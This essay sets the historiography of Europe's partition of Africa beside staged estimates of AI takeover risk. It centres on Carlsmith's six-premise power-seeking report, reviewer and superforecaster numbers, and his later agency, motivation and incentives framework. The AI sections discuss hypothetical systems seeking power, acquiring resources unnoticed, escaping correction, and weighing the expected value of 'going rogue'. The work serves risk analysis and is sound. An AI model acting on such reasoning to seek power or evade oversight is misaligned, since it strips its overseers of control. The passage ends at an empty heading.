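# Means, motive and opportunity: what the conquest of Africa implies for staged estimates of AI takeover risk

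## Means, motive and opportunity in the partition of Africa

The partition of Africa, or the Scramble for Africa, was the European conquest and division of nearly all of the continent, mostly between about 1880 and 1914. Britain, France, Germany, Portugal, Italy, Spain and King Leopold II of Belgium all took territory. Historians who try to explain it end up looking for the means that made conquest feasible, the motives that made Europeans want it, and the opportunities that circumstances in Africa and in European politics gave them.

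AI takeover is the outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Some estimates of its probability split it into steps, assign each step a probability and multiply, so each added step lowers the estimate. But the conditions for the conquest of Africa may not have been independent of one another. If they made one another more likely, someone who had multiplied their separate probabilities in 1870 would have reached far too low a number, and estimates of AI takeover may have the same problem.

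### The partition in outline

European traders had worked the African coasts since the fifteenth century but ruled little of the interior. Bolt (2016), in the textbook chapter *The Partitioning of Africa*, lists few places under European rule before 1880: Algeria, small administrations on the coasts of Sierra Leone and the Gold Coast (now Ghana), and the Cape Colony, which the Dutch founded in 1652 and the British took over in the nineteenth century. France also had posts in Senegal and a naval base in Gabon, and Portugal held part of Angola. African states and malaria kept Europeans out of the hinterland. Between a quarter and half of the Europeans who travelled to tropical Africa in the first half of the nineteenth century died, mostly from malaria.

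Some historians date the start of the partition to 1882, when Britain occupied Egypt, and others to 1884, when Germany entered. *On the causes of the partition of Central Africa, 1875-85* (Foeken, 1995) finds that two individuals made the first moves in that region earlier. Leopold II wanted a colony, though neither the Belgian state nor Belgian business did. In 1876 he convened a geographical conference in Brussels, ostensibly to bring civilisation to Central Africa and end the slave trade there, and he later hired the explorer Henry Morton Stanley to open up the Congo River. Between 1879 and 1884 Stanley and his men founded some 35 posts and concluded over 400 treaties, in which more than 2,000 African leaders ceded their sovereign rights, at least on paper, in return for protection. Stanley's competitor, the naval officer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, was claiming the north bank for France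 on an expedition from which the French government had officially dissociated itself.

States took over in November 1882, when the French parliament ratified Brazza's treaties. Portugal, Britain and then Germany moved to protect what they saw as their interests in the Congo basin. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had always rejected colonies, but in 1884 and 1885 he annexed four stretches of African territory within ten months. He also convened the Berlin Conference, which ran from November 1884 to February 1885. As Koponen (1993) explains in *The Partition of Africa*, the diplomats there officially set up a free-trade area in the Congo basin, guaranteed navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and agreed rules for taking possession of land. The powers settled most of the boundaries in later agreements, not at the conference, as many people believe they did.

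Occupying the territory took decades more. Britain fought the Sokoto Caliphate in northern Nigeria until 1903 and the Igbo in the south until 1910, and European governments were still settling colonial borders in the 1920s. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent. British territory ran from Egypt to South Africa, interrupted only by German East Africa, and French territory ran from Senegal far into Central Africa. Koponen counts forty-odd colonies, while Bolt counts more than fifty.

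Writers on European empire often say that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. These figures come from D. K. Fieldhouse's *Economics and Empire* (1973), which gave no source for them, as Hoffman (2015) points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*. Hoffman redid the calculation, leaving out Antarctica, and got between 83.0 and 84.4 percent for 1914, which supports Fieldhouse's figure. The 1800 figure is less certain. Hoffman's estimates for that year run from 36 to 51 percent, depending on how much of the land that Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia was under their control. If the highest estimate is right, the gain over the century shrinks from about 49 percentage points to 32 or 33. The count also includes Europe itself, the Russian Empire and former colonies such as the United States, so it is a poor gauge of what happened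 in Africa.

### Headrick's three conditions

In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to his book *Power over Peoples*, Daniel Headrick (2010) complains that historians had studied the motives of missionaries, merchants, soldiers and politicians in great detail, but most took for granted that Europeans could do what they wanted. A few called the means "prerequisites" without discussing them further. Headrick argues that "events require not only motives and opportunities but also means", which in the nineteenth century were chiefly steam engines, better firearms and medical advances.

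Headrick writes that historians now accept technology as a necessary but not sufficient explanation for the new European empires in Africa and Asia. The conquests would not have happened without it, but a state can have a powerful tool and choose not to use it, as the nuclear powers have done with their atomic weapons since 1945. Headrick thinks states usually give in to the temptation to use such tools, and he counts a technological lead as a motive in its own right. He also warns against turning a conclusion about one century into a law of history, since conquests and failures at other times may need other explanations.

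He lists motives and devotes the rest of the book to means. He mentions opportunity but never defines it. As a working definition, an opportunity is a circumstance outside the conqueror that leaves an opening, such as divided opponents or rivals who stand aside. The circumstance must be outside the conqueror because otherwise a good rifle would count as an opportunity too.

Even with that definition, the categories overlap. Bolt names five factors that enabled the conquest. Quinine, used against malaria from the 1840s, cut European deaths. Cheaper and better guns, and later the Maxim machine gun, made fighting easier. Steamships lowered transport costs enough to make direct trade between Europe and Africa profitable. European governments had become better at administration, starting with France after its revolution. The fifth factor is racism. A belief in one's own superiority makes a person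 feel entitled to rule, so racism belongs with the motive for conquest at least as much as with the ability to carry it out.

Weapons are hard to place under a single heading. Every West African state owned many firearms, often acquired through the slave trade, but most were old and heavy and very few were machine guns. The military means of conquest was therefore the gap between the two sides' weapons, which was widest between 1880 and 1920. Since the weapons African states held were a circumstance external to the conqueror, the gap could also be classed as opportunity. A historian can describe it once without classifying it, but anyone who assigns a number to each heading has to decide where it belongs and avoid counting it twice.

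### What Europeans wanted

The oldest of the famous explanations is financial. J. A. Hobson, an English liberal, argued in *Imperialism* (1902) that low wages left workers unable to buy what industry produced. Profits then piled up with people who could not invest them well at home, and certain groups of capitalists, whom he saw as parasites, pressed governments to secure outlets abroad. Hobson thought this was avoidable, because the pressure would go away if workers could buy more. Lenin, who took up a similar argument, thought capitalism could not do without expansion.

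The theory fits the investment figures for Africa poorly. Foeken points out that the main powers sent little capital there even after the conquest, and that most of it went to Egypt and South Africa, where European control predated the Scramble. France and Germany invested mostly within Europe, while Italy and Portugal took colonies despite being short of capital. Koponen objects, with some justification, that critics have attacked a straw man, since Hobson and Lenin were mainly writing about European aggression from the 1890s onwards. A weaker version of the theory is also consistent with the figures: Europeans may have acted on hopes of profit that later came to nothing. Europe was in a long depression from 1873, exporters wanted markets, and explorers came home with tales of riches.

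Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher replaced Hobson's profit motive with a strategic one. In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961) they argued that British ministers cared above all about the routes to India. Egypt had gone bankrupt in the mid-1870s, and Britain and France took joint control of its finances. When Egyptians rebelled against this control, Britain occupied the country in 1882 to protect the Suez Canal. France got no compensation, Anglo-French cooperation broke down, and the rivalry spread across the continent. In South Africa, on their reading, Afrikaner nationalism threatened the other route to India and drew Britain in further. They wrote that without the occupation of Egypt there was no reason to expect the international scrambles to begin when they did.

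The dates count against their theory. The French had begun pushing inland from Senegal in 1879, and Stanley and Brazza were on the Congo in the same period, so Koponen finds it hard to accept that Egypt caused a race that was already well under way. He gives Egypt a smaller role, that of drawing the British state much deeper into African affairs. Bolt objects that the theory fits little beyond Egypt and South Africa.

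Peter Cain and Anthony Hopkins returned to an economic explanation but emphasised finance over industry. In articles from 1980 onwards, they argued that historians had overstated the role of British industry. They pointed instead to "gentlemanly capitalism", an alliance between the landed class and the bankers, merchants and investors of the City of London, the capital's financial district, who moved in the same circles as the politicians. On this view, defending the canal is hard to separate from defending Britain's creditors in Egypt. Koponen similarly argues that ministers guarded the sea route to India largely because India was of primary importance to the British economy. More generally, he doubts that anyone can keep "economic" and "strategic" motives separate for long.

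Other powers had different motives. Bismarck wanted to win the October 1884 election and improve relations with France, and a colonial policy directed against Britain served both aims. Portuguese leaders appealed to four centuries of colonial history to calm discontent at home. Some Italian politicians felt that a great power could not hold back once Germany had acted. Men on the spot, including restless officers at remote posts, annexed land on their own initiative and left their governments to respond afterwards.

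Like nearly everyone in Europe, most of these people did not know what the African interior contained. Koponen writes that few politicians believed the most glowing reports, but none dared rule out that the land might be worth something, and each feared that a rival with high tariffs would shut his traders out. He describes the Africa they fought over as a mirage. If he is right, the motive depended on uncertainty and a competitor rather than on good evidence of gain.

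### What left them an opening

Political divisions in Africa gave European commanders one kind of opportunity. In what is now Nigeria, the British fought the Yoruba in 1892 and 1893, Benin in 1897 and then the Sokoto Caliphate, whose provinces each had to fight alone. The French signed treaties with two rival empires of the western savannah, the Tukulor and the Mandinke. The rulers took these as guarantees against attack, and the Tukulor helped the French against other societies in the region, but within a few years France had attacked both empires. African rulers also exploited these divisions where they could. In the early 1890s the elite of Buganda, a kingdom in present-day Uganda, gave the British military and political help against its neighbours Toro, Bunyoro and Ankole, and in return Buganda received a favoured place in the protectorate.

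Rivalry between organised states helped the invaders far more than a lack of unity did. Some of the hardest opponents to conquer were societies with no central government. Nobody could surrender on behalf of the Igbo, so each time the British conquered one area, other groups rose against them and forced them to redirect their campaigns. France needed twenty years to subdue the decentralised communities in the forests of Côte d'Ivoire.

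Robinson later argued, in 1972, that Europeans could neither have conquered nor governed their colonies without collaborators among local elites, and that Britain invaded Egypt when it ran short of them. The historian A. Adu Boahen suggests that elites cooperated because Europeans at first treated chiefs as equals, many rulers wanted protection from neighbours or their own subjects, and trade looked promising. Alcohol, lavish gifts and deceit also played a part in some cases. Foeken accepts that collaboration helps explain the speed of the conquest but doubts that it decided the outcome. France took most of West Africa by force, and he thinks the partition would only have taken longer if Africans everywhere had resisted.

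That last step is questionable because European governments worried about cost. The British government was very reluctant to annex Buganda because of the expense, and gave way only after missionaries had won over public opinion. A much longer conquest would have cost more, and some governments might have decided against it. If so, the lack of collaborators would have weakened the wish to conquer as well as slowing the conquest.

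European diplomacy supplied the other kind of opening, most clearly in the Congo, where the great powers' fear of one another helped Leopold, whom none of them took seriously. His private association had no strong army and no state behind it. In April 1884 he promised France first refusal on his possessions if he ever had to give them up. Britain and Germany now faced the prospect of a French Congo with French tariffs if Leopold failed. They much preferred a weak king who promised free trade, and both recognised his association as a sovereign power before the end of the year.

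A school of historians goes further and looks for the causes of the partition in Africa itself. In their essay in *The Partition of Africa*, Robinson and Gallagher extend the thesis of their book to the other European participants. They emphasise African developments and deny that imperialism caused the partition. This approach is good at explaining why Europeans went to one place and not another, but Koponen judges that it cannot stand alone because it leaves out the motive, namely why powers that had almost totally neglected the interior suddenly cared about it.

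### Necessary is not the same as independent

In probability theory, an outcome is *conjunctive* if it requires all of its conditions to hold. Suppose a visitor wants lunch at the only restaurant on a small island. Lunch is a conjunctive outcome because the ferry must sail and the restaurant must open.

Suppose that over 100 winter days the ferry sails on 60 and the restaurant opens on 60. If the two were unrelated, the restaurant would open on 60 percent of the days when the ferry sails, so the visitor could have lunch on 36 days (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). This is *independence*, which means that learning that one condition holds does not change the probability of the other.

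Restaurant owners, however, look at the same sky as ferry captains, and they live off the passengers. Let the owner open on 54 of the 60 days when the ferry sails, and on only 6 of the 40 days when it does not. She still opens on 60 days in all. But the probability that she opens *given* that the ferry sails, a *conditional probability*, is now 54 out of 60, or 0.9. The rule that always holds for a conjunction, independent or not, is

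P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and here it gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Lunch is possible on 54 days, half as many again as before, although neither the ferry nor the restaurant has become any more reliable taken by itself.

The ferry is still necessary, because the visitor gets no lunch on a day when it stays in port, whatever the owner does. But a condition can be necessary for an outcome without being independent of the other conditions, since its presence may change their odds. Headrick's claim that technology was necessary for the conquest therefore does not settle whether Europeans would have wanted the African interior just as much without steamships and quinine.

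In summer a water taxi also runs, so the ferry is no longer necessary for crossing the water. The crossing is then *disjunctive*, meaning it requires only one of several conditions.

### Coincidence or conjuncture

Bolt calls the motives for the partition a series of triggers, and thinks that if one had not gone off, a combination of the others may well have been enough. Combining this with Headrick's scheme, conquest needed means, motive and opportunity, but the motive could be markets, prestige, the route to India, or some blend of these. Listing more motives therefore does not add more conditions that all had to be met. It may even make the conquest look more likely, because there were more ways for someone to want it.

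Foeken tested the list against one case, the partition of Central Africa. He considered thirteen economic, political, elite and local theories, and none could explain why expansion started there. In the second half of the 1870s the European powers were not yet strong economic or political rivals in the region, and liberal ideas of free trade still prevailed. Expansion started because Leopold and Brazza had imperial ambitions and happened to have the money or connections to act on them. Leopold used his own funds, and Brazza had a family friend who had just become minister for the navy.

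Foeken finds that the general theories do all explain something about the outcome, the treaties that governments signed between 1882 and 1885, and that they explain it better in combination. From 1882 the economic depression was having an effect, protectionism was spreading, Bismarck was working to keep France isolated, keen imperialists such as Jules Ferry had come to power in Paris, and Britain had occupied Egypt. Foeken acknowledges that his verdict depends partly on how imperialism is defined. The theories fit the partition of Central Africa reasonably well if only states can be imperialist, because it then started in 1882, but not if a king acting as a private person counts, which moves the start to 1879.

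Foeken reports that historians generally identify three deeper changes underlying the thirteen theories: new transport and communications, a shift in the distribution of power within Europe, and a turn from liberalism to nationalism and racism. G. N. Sanderson had looked for causes at this level in his 1974 essay "The European Partition of Africa: Coincidence or Conjuncture?", which also opens Penrose's 1975 volume, *European Imperialism and the Partition of Africa*. According to Foeken, Sanderson called these causes "changing stabilizing factors". In ordinary usage, a coincidence is a chance meeting of separate chains of events, while a conjuncture is a situation in which several things change together. If the factors that had kept the old order stable gave way, several powers could have become free to act at about the same time, and no long run of luck would be needed to explain the timing.

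The opening of Sanderson's later chapter (1985), in *The European Partition of Africa*, leans towards conjuncture. Steam had shrunk the globe, he writes, so industrial societies began to see the world's markets and resources as limited. At the same time, mechanised industry was producing more than customers at home and abroad would buy, and prices and profits fell until the mid-1890s. The industrial growth that put steamships on the oceans thus also prompted the search for new markets. In probability theory, this is a common cause, which raises the probability of several conditions at once.

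Phimister (1992), in *Unscrambling the scramble*, a survey of the dispute among historians, quotes Barrie Ratcliffe's complaint that it is not enough to call the partition "the convergence of many different chains of events". The complaint is reasonable, because calling it a convergence doesn't explain why the chains met when they did. If they met purely by chance, the partition was an unlikely accident that a forecaster in 1870 would have been right to discount.

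Koponen comes closest to explaining how the causes combined. He argues that the motives and local factors have to be weighed and ranked, not simply added up, and that they formed a web of interacting "necessary" and "sufficient" causes. Industrial capitalism and the rivalry it fed set the conditions. Soldiers, traders and explorers acted first, and ministers who had wanted to stay out then made the decisions. Koponen is tempted by the idea that, given the premises, the partition could hardly have gone otherwise. But he grants that one can also argue that most of the causal links were contingent and that each of these might have failed.

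## How staged estimates of AI takeover are built

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most detailed staged estimates of AI takeover. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He laid out six premises that lead from the building of advanced AI systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070, gave each a probability, multiplied them and got about 5 percent. He picked 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

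The estimate covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek and gain power that nobody meant them to have. It excludes, for example, a dictator using obedient AI systems to seize a country.

### Which AI systems the estimate covers

Carlsmith's premises are about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
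- **Agentic planning:** the system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans.

AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, plans ahead but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either if it isn't using the plan to pursue an objective. But a group of limited systems could qualify together. One could propose plans for a company, a second predict their earnings, a third check whether they were legal, and a fourth assign the tasks.

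Carlsmith deliberately set a fairly low threshold for capability. He wanted a condition that any dangerous system would have to meet, and he accepted that some systems would meet it without posing much of a threat. The first premise can therefore be true even when humanity is nowhere near losing control.

### The six premises

**Feasibility (65 percent).** By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith relied on forecasts available in 2021. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 at above 65 percent, using a model that started from the computing power of the human brain and extrapolated trends in machine learning. The forecast on the site Metaculus was a 54 percent chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave answers for 2066 that ranged from 3 percent to over 50 percent, depending on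 how the question was worded.

**Incentives (80 percent).** There will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith's main reason is that planning and awareness are useful for much of the work people want AI to do, such as running a company or a series of experiments. These abilities might also result from the cheapest training methods, or emerge in sophisticated systems whose designers never aimed for them.

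**Difficulty of alignment (40 percent).** An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Carlsmith compares this to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. The premise is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Training selects systems that score well on measured behaviour, without directly setting or revealing their objectives. On the other hand, a system only has to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, and developers will be watching for deception.

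**Harmful power-seeking after deployment (65 percent).** Some deployed APS systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought this fairly likely given the earlier premises, because there would be unsafe systems that were tempting to deploy, and some developers would be less careful than others. But he expected smaller failures to come first as warnings, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond.

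**Disempowerment (40 percent).** The power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. This goes far beyond $1 trillion of damage. An AI system would have to acquire computing power, money and people or machines to do its work, often without anyone noticing. Each failure might bring recalls, new laws or bans, and Carlsmith points out that countries have held back from human cloning and cut their use of nuclear power. These defences could fail if AI systems improved too fast, or if careful developers fell behind because of their safety measures.

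**Existential catastrophe (95 percent).** The loss of power will drastically reduce the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. Someone could accept the first five premises and reject this one, for instance because they expect the AI systems to create a good future themselves. Carlsmith admits he had not thought much about this premise.

AI takeover happens at the fifth premise. The sixth is a judgement about how bad it would be.

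### From six values to 5 percent

Imagine 1,000 possible futures. Carlsmith's values say how many of them get past each premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith's value | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 650 |
| Incentives | 80% | 520 |
| Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 208 |
| Harmful power-seeking | 65% | 135 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 54 |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

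Multiplying all six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5.1 percent. The probability of takeover alone, which leaves out the last premise, is about 5.4 percent.

This calculation does not assume that the premises are independent, because each value is conditional on all the earlier premises. The 40 percent for alignment applies only to the 520 futures in which APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. It is the rule from the ferry and the restaurant with more steps added:

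P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

An appendix to the report shows how much the conditions can matter. In it, Carlsmith reruns the argument with three premises, leaving out incentives. The value for alignment falls from 40 to 35 percent, because an unsafe system is less likely to look attractive without strong incentives. By his numbers, 80 of every 100 futures in which APS systems are feasible have strong incentives, and alignment is much harder in 40 percent of those 80, or 32. A total of 35 leaves only 3 among the other 20, so his figures imply a value of roughly 15 percent without strong incentives, against 40 percent with them. He rounded the numbers behind this estimate, but it still shows that he treated the two premises as connected.

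Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each is conditional on the earlier premises, but Carlsmith warns that people may still be bad at imagining that four or five premises have come true. He also regards the product as a lower bound, because a developer might build an APS system out of curiosity without a strong incentive, or a system that fell short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

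He also did not claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen to above 10 percent. He left the six original values in place, so readers can't tell from the note which premises he had changed his mind about. The total could double without a large change in any one value. Raising the first five to 80, 90, 50, 70 and 45 percent, for example, would bring it to almost 11 percent.

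Some of the evidence Carlsmith had used was also changing quickly. *Summary existential risk from power-seeking AI* reports that by September 2023 Metaculus had raised its estimate of the chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 to over 90 percent. In the shorter essay it summarises, Carlsmith kept his total of more than 10 percent. The 65 percent for feasibility is best read as a judgement made in 2021.

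### What the 80 percent for incentives means

The second premise has caused its own dispute. In August 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, attacked the estimate in the comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He described it as giving only an 80 percent chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. If Carlsmith had written that, it would look absurd today, when AI companies openly compete to build agents.

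Other commenters replied that the report had not claimed this. A strong incentive to build something is different from somebody trying to build it, and the definition of an APS system is much stricter than that of "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in an unusually broad sense. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. The missing 20 percent is mostly the chance that planning and strategic awareness are not needed for much, so that collections of specialised systems do nearly all the work. This doubt is about which designs will be most used, and has little to do with whether anyone wants powerful AI.

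But the word "strong" remains vague. The commenter who had corrected Yudkowsky put the premise at about 90 percent. Someone else offered to bet against him, suggesting that spending more than $1 billion a year towards such systems should count as a strong incentive. The first commenter had meant something much larger, and only at the time when APS systems could be built. He put his remaining 10 percent on some other design being more competitive by then. They were disagreeing about the threshold at least as much as about AI. Carlsmith had conceded that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market, and this exchange supports that view.

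### What the reviewers and superforecasters thought

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the draft. Carlsmith (2021) published twelve of them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* between December 2021 and July 2023. Ten of the reviewers are named: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The other two, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, are anonymous.

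Good Judgment, a forecasting company, then collected reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's views as a team, and last updated their estimates in May 2023. The table gives their medians from that final round, along with estimates from the reviewers who put a number on at least five premises.

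| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment | Harmful power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
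| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (2023) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

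Soares used fewer steps. He gave 85 percent to feasibility, 95 percent to something like the alignment premise, and 95 percent to catastrophe if both held, for a combined probability of over 77 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought 5 percent was much too low. The computer scientist was almost certain that APS systems would be feasible, yet gave disempowerment far less than 1 percent and all the premises together less than 0.001 percent.

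The stated totals do not always equal the product of the premises' probabilities. Kokotajlo's six values multiply to about 44 percent, but his total was 65 percent. He worried, among other things, that splitting the argument into stages might distort the result. Lifland's values do multiply to his total of 30 percent, but in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he suspected that Carlsmith's way of dividing the risk pushed everyone's estimates down.

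### Which premises drive the spread

Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, the ratio between two people's values for a premise determines how much it contributes to the gap between their totals. Thorstad's total is over 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and two premises account for most of the gap. His value for alignment is 400 times lower and his value for disempowerment is 80 times lower. He doubted that permanent disempowerment would happen, and he wanted a better positive argument for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for such a wide range of goals that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to seek it.

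Final estimates can also end up far apart without any extreme values. Garfinkel's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.4 percent and Kokotajlo's to 44 percent, more than a hundred times as high, though the two never differ by more than a factor of five on a single premise. They differ most on alignment, followed by disempowerment and feasibility. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be hard, thought the world might get no useful warnings, and doubted it would respond adequately even if it got them.

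The premise about incentives explains little of the spread in estimates, since most people give it a probability between 50 and 90 percent. The last premise matters more than readers might expect from its place in the argument. Aschenbrenner halved his total at that step because he thought AI systems that escaped correction would probably have only slightly wrong values, and might even have better values than humans.

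Comparing single premises is risky, though, because people put the same belief in different places. Both Aschenbrenner and the software engineer were optimistic that humans would notice and correct dangerous systems. The engineer counted this under harmful power-seeking, which he put at 10 percent, and then gave disempowerment a 90 percent chance if such power-seeking happened anyway. Aschenbrenner counted it under disempowerment, which he put at 20 percent, after giving harmful power-seeking 65 percent. Multiplying the two steps gives 9 percent for the engineer and 13 percent for Aschenbrenner, which are much closer than their estimates for either step. Historians can similarly count African firearms under means or under opportunity.

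Over the first three premises, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith. Their medians leave 418 futures out of 1,000, about twice his 208. After the fourth premise the totals are close, at 104 for the superforecasters and 135 for Carlsmith. Of those futures, the superforecasters expected 5 percent to end in disempowerment and Carlsmith expected 40 percent, which leaves 5 futures and 54. So the superforecasters thought that misaligned AI systems could well do $1 trillion of damage, but that humans would almost always keep or regain control.

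The product of their medians is 0.2 percent, but the total they stated was 1 percent. This need not be a mistake, because a group's medians don't have to multiply to its median total, even when each person's own probabilities multiply correctly. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. The first gives 90 and 20 percent, the second 20 and 90, and the third 20 and 20. The median for each premise is 20 percent, and the product of those medians is 4 percent. But the forecasters' own totals are 18, 18 and 4 percent, so the median total is 18 percent.

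Part of the gap also comes from the date. On a supplementary question, the superforecasters estimated a 6 percent chance that out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause a catastrophe by 2200, if AGI arrived by 2070. They put the chance of AGI arriving by 2070 at 40 percent.

Carlsmith did not move far towards the forecasters' lower estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much a good record on short-term questions showed about their ability to predict events decades away. He also thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. But he counted their estimates as some evidence against his own view.

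### Other ways of dividing the risk

The argument can be divided into claims other than Carlsmith's six. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a closely related set, which adds, for example, the precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. In *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) make five claims. The fifth, that the problem is neglected and that work on it could help, is a reason to choose a career in the field and does not affect the probability of takeover.

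The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) divides the sources of risk into a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) and its affordances, which include the tools it can use and how closely people oversee it. A developer can examine these separately. The Code does not put them in a sequence or attach probabilities to them.

Carlsmith later drew up a different division too. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, asks what would have to be true of an AI system for it to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in problematic and unintended ways. He names three sets of prerequisites:

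- **Agency:** the system can plan, its plans actually drive its behaviour, it sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and it considers going rogue as one of its options.
- **Motivation:** the system cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives:** taking everything into account, going rogue is the better choice from the system's point of view.

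His use of "incentives" can cause confusion, because in 2021 he meant people's reasons for building APS systems, and in 2025 he meant an AI system's reasons for seeking power once it exists.

Carlsmith expects developers to meet the first two sets more or less by default, since a good AI employee would need most of the same properties. In 2021 he thought the systems of the day lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2025 he thought existing AI agents already met many of the prerequisites. He is much less sure about incentives, and says his earlier work left this part of the argument too vague. For an AI system to seek power, it must prefer that gamble to its best alternative, not merely find power useful in some way.

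He breaks that choice into the chance of success and four attitudes: how much the system wants the pay-out, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how much it dislikes failing, and how satisfied it is with the best option that does not involve going rogue. Written as an expected value, with *p* as the chance of success, going rogue is the better choice if

*p* × (pay-out − dislike of the path) − (1 − *p*) × dislike of failure > value of the best alternative

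Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system, steal $10 million and go on the run. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. Suppose she values the money at 10, lying and stealing at −3, getting caught at −8, and keeping her job at 2. The theft is then worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 8 = −0.5, which is less than the value of keeping her job, so she stays honest. If her chance of success rises to 95 percent and what she wants stays the same, the theft is worth 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 8 = 6.25, and she steals.

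The framework suggests two ways to keep an AI system safe. *Motivation control* shapes the system's goals, and *option control* shapes what it can do and what would happen if it tried. Societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI safety have paid too much attention to the extreme cases, in which safety depends entirely on one of the two.

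Much of the older literature assumed an AI system so powerful that it could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such a system would have little reason to worry about failure, and if it objected to one route, it could probably find another that it minded less. Even a slight preference for having taken over might then be enough to make it try. Carlsmith considers this situation worryingly plausible but thinks people may well be able to avoid it. He finds it much harder to see how they could avoid a broader vulnerability, in which humanity stays in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because people succeed in restricting their options.

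## Which historical cause corresponds to which AI stage

Historians usually apply means, motive and opportunity to one actor, the conqueror. Carlsmith's premises involve both the developers, who decide whether to build and deploy an AI system, and the system, which may then seek power for itself. Comparing the two schemes therefore requires identifying whose means and motive each premise is about.

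| Premise | Nearest counterpart in the partition of Africa | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | An armed expedition into the interior becomes possible and affordable | Means |
| Incentives | A king, company or government has reasons to pay for one | Motive of the sender |
| Difficulty of alignment | It is hard to find useful agents who will keep to their instructions | All three |
| Harmful power-seeking | Agents abroad take territory that nobody told them to take | Motive and opportunity of the agent |
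| Disempowerment | The seizures spread until almost no African state is independent | Means, measured against the opposition |
| Existential catastrophe | The verdict on what colonial rule did to the people under it | None |

### Whose means and whose motive

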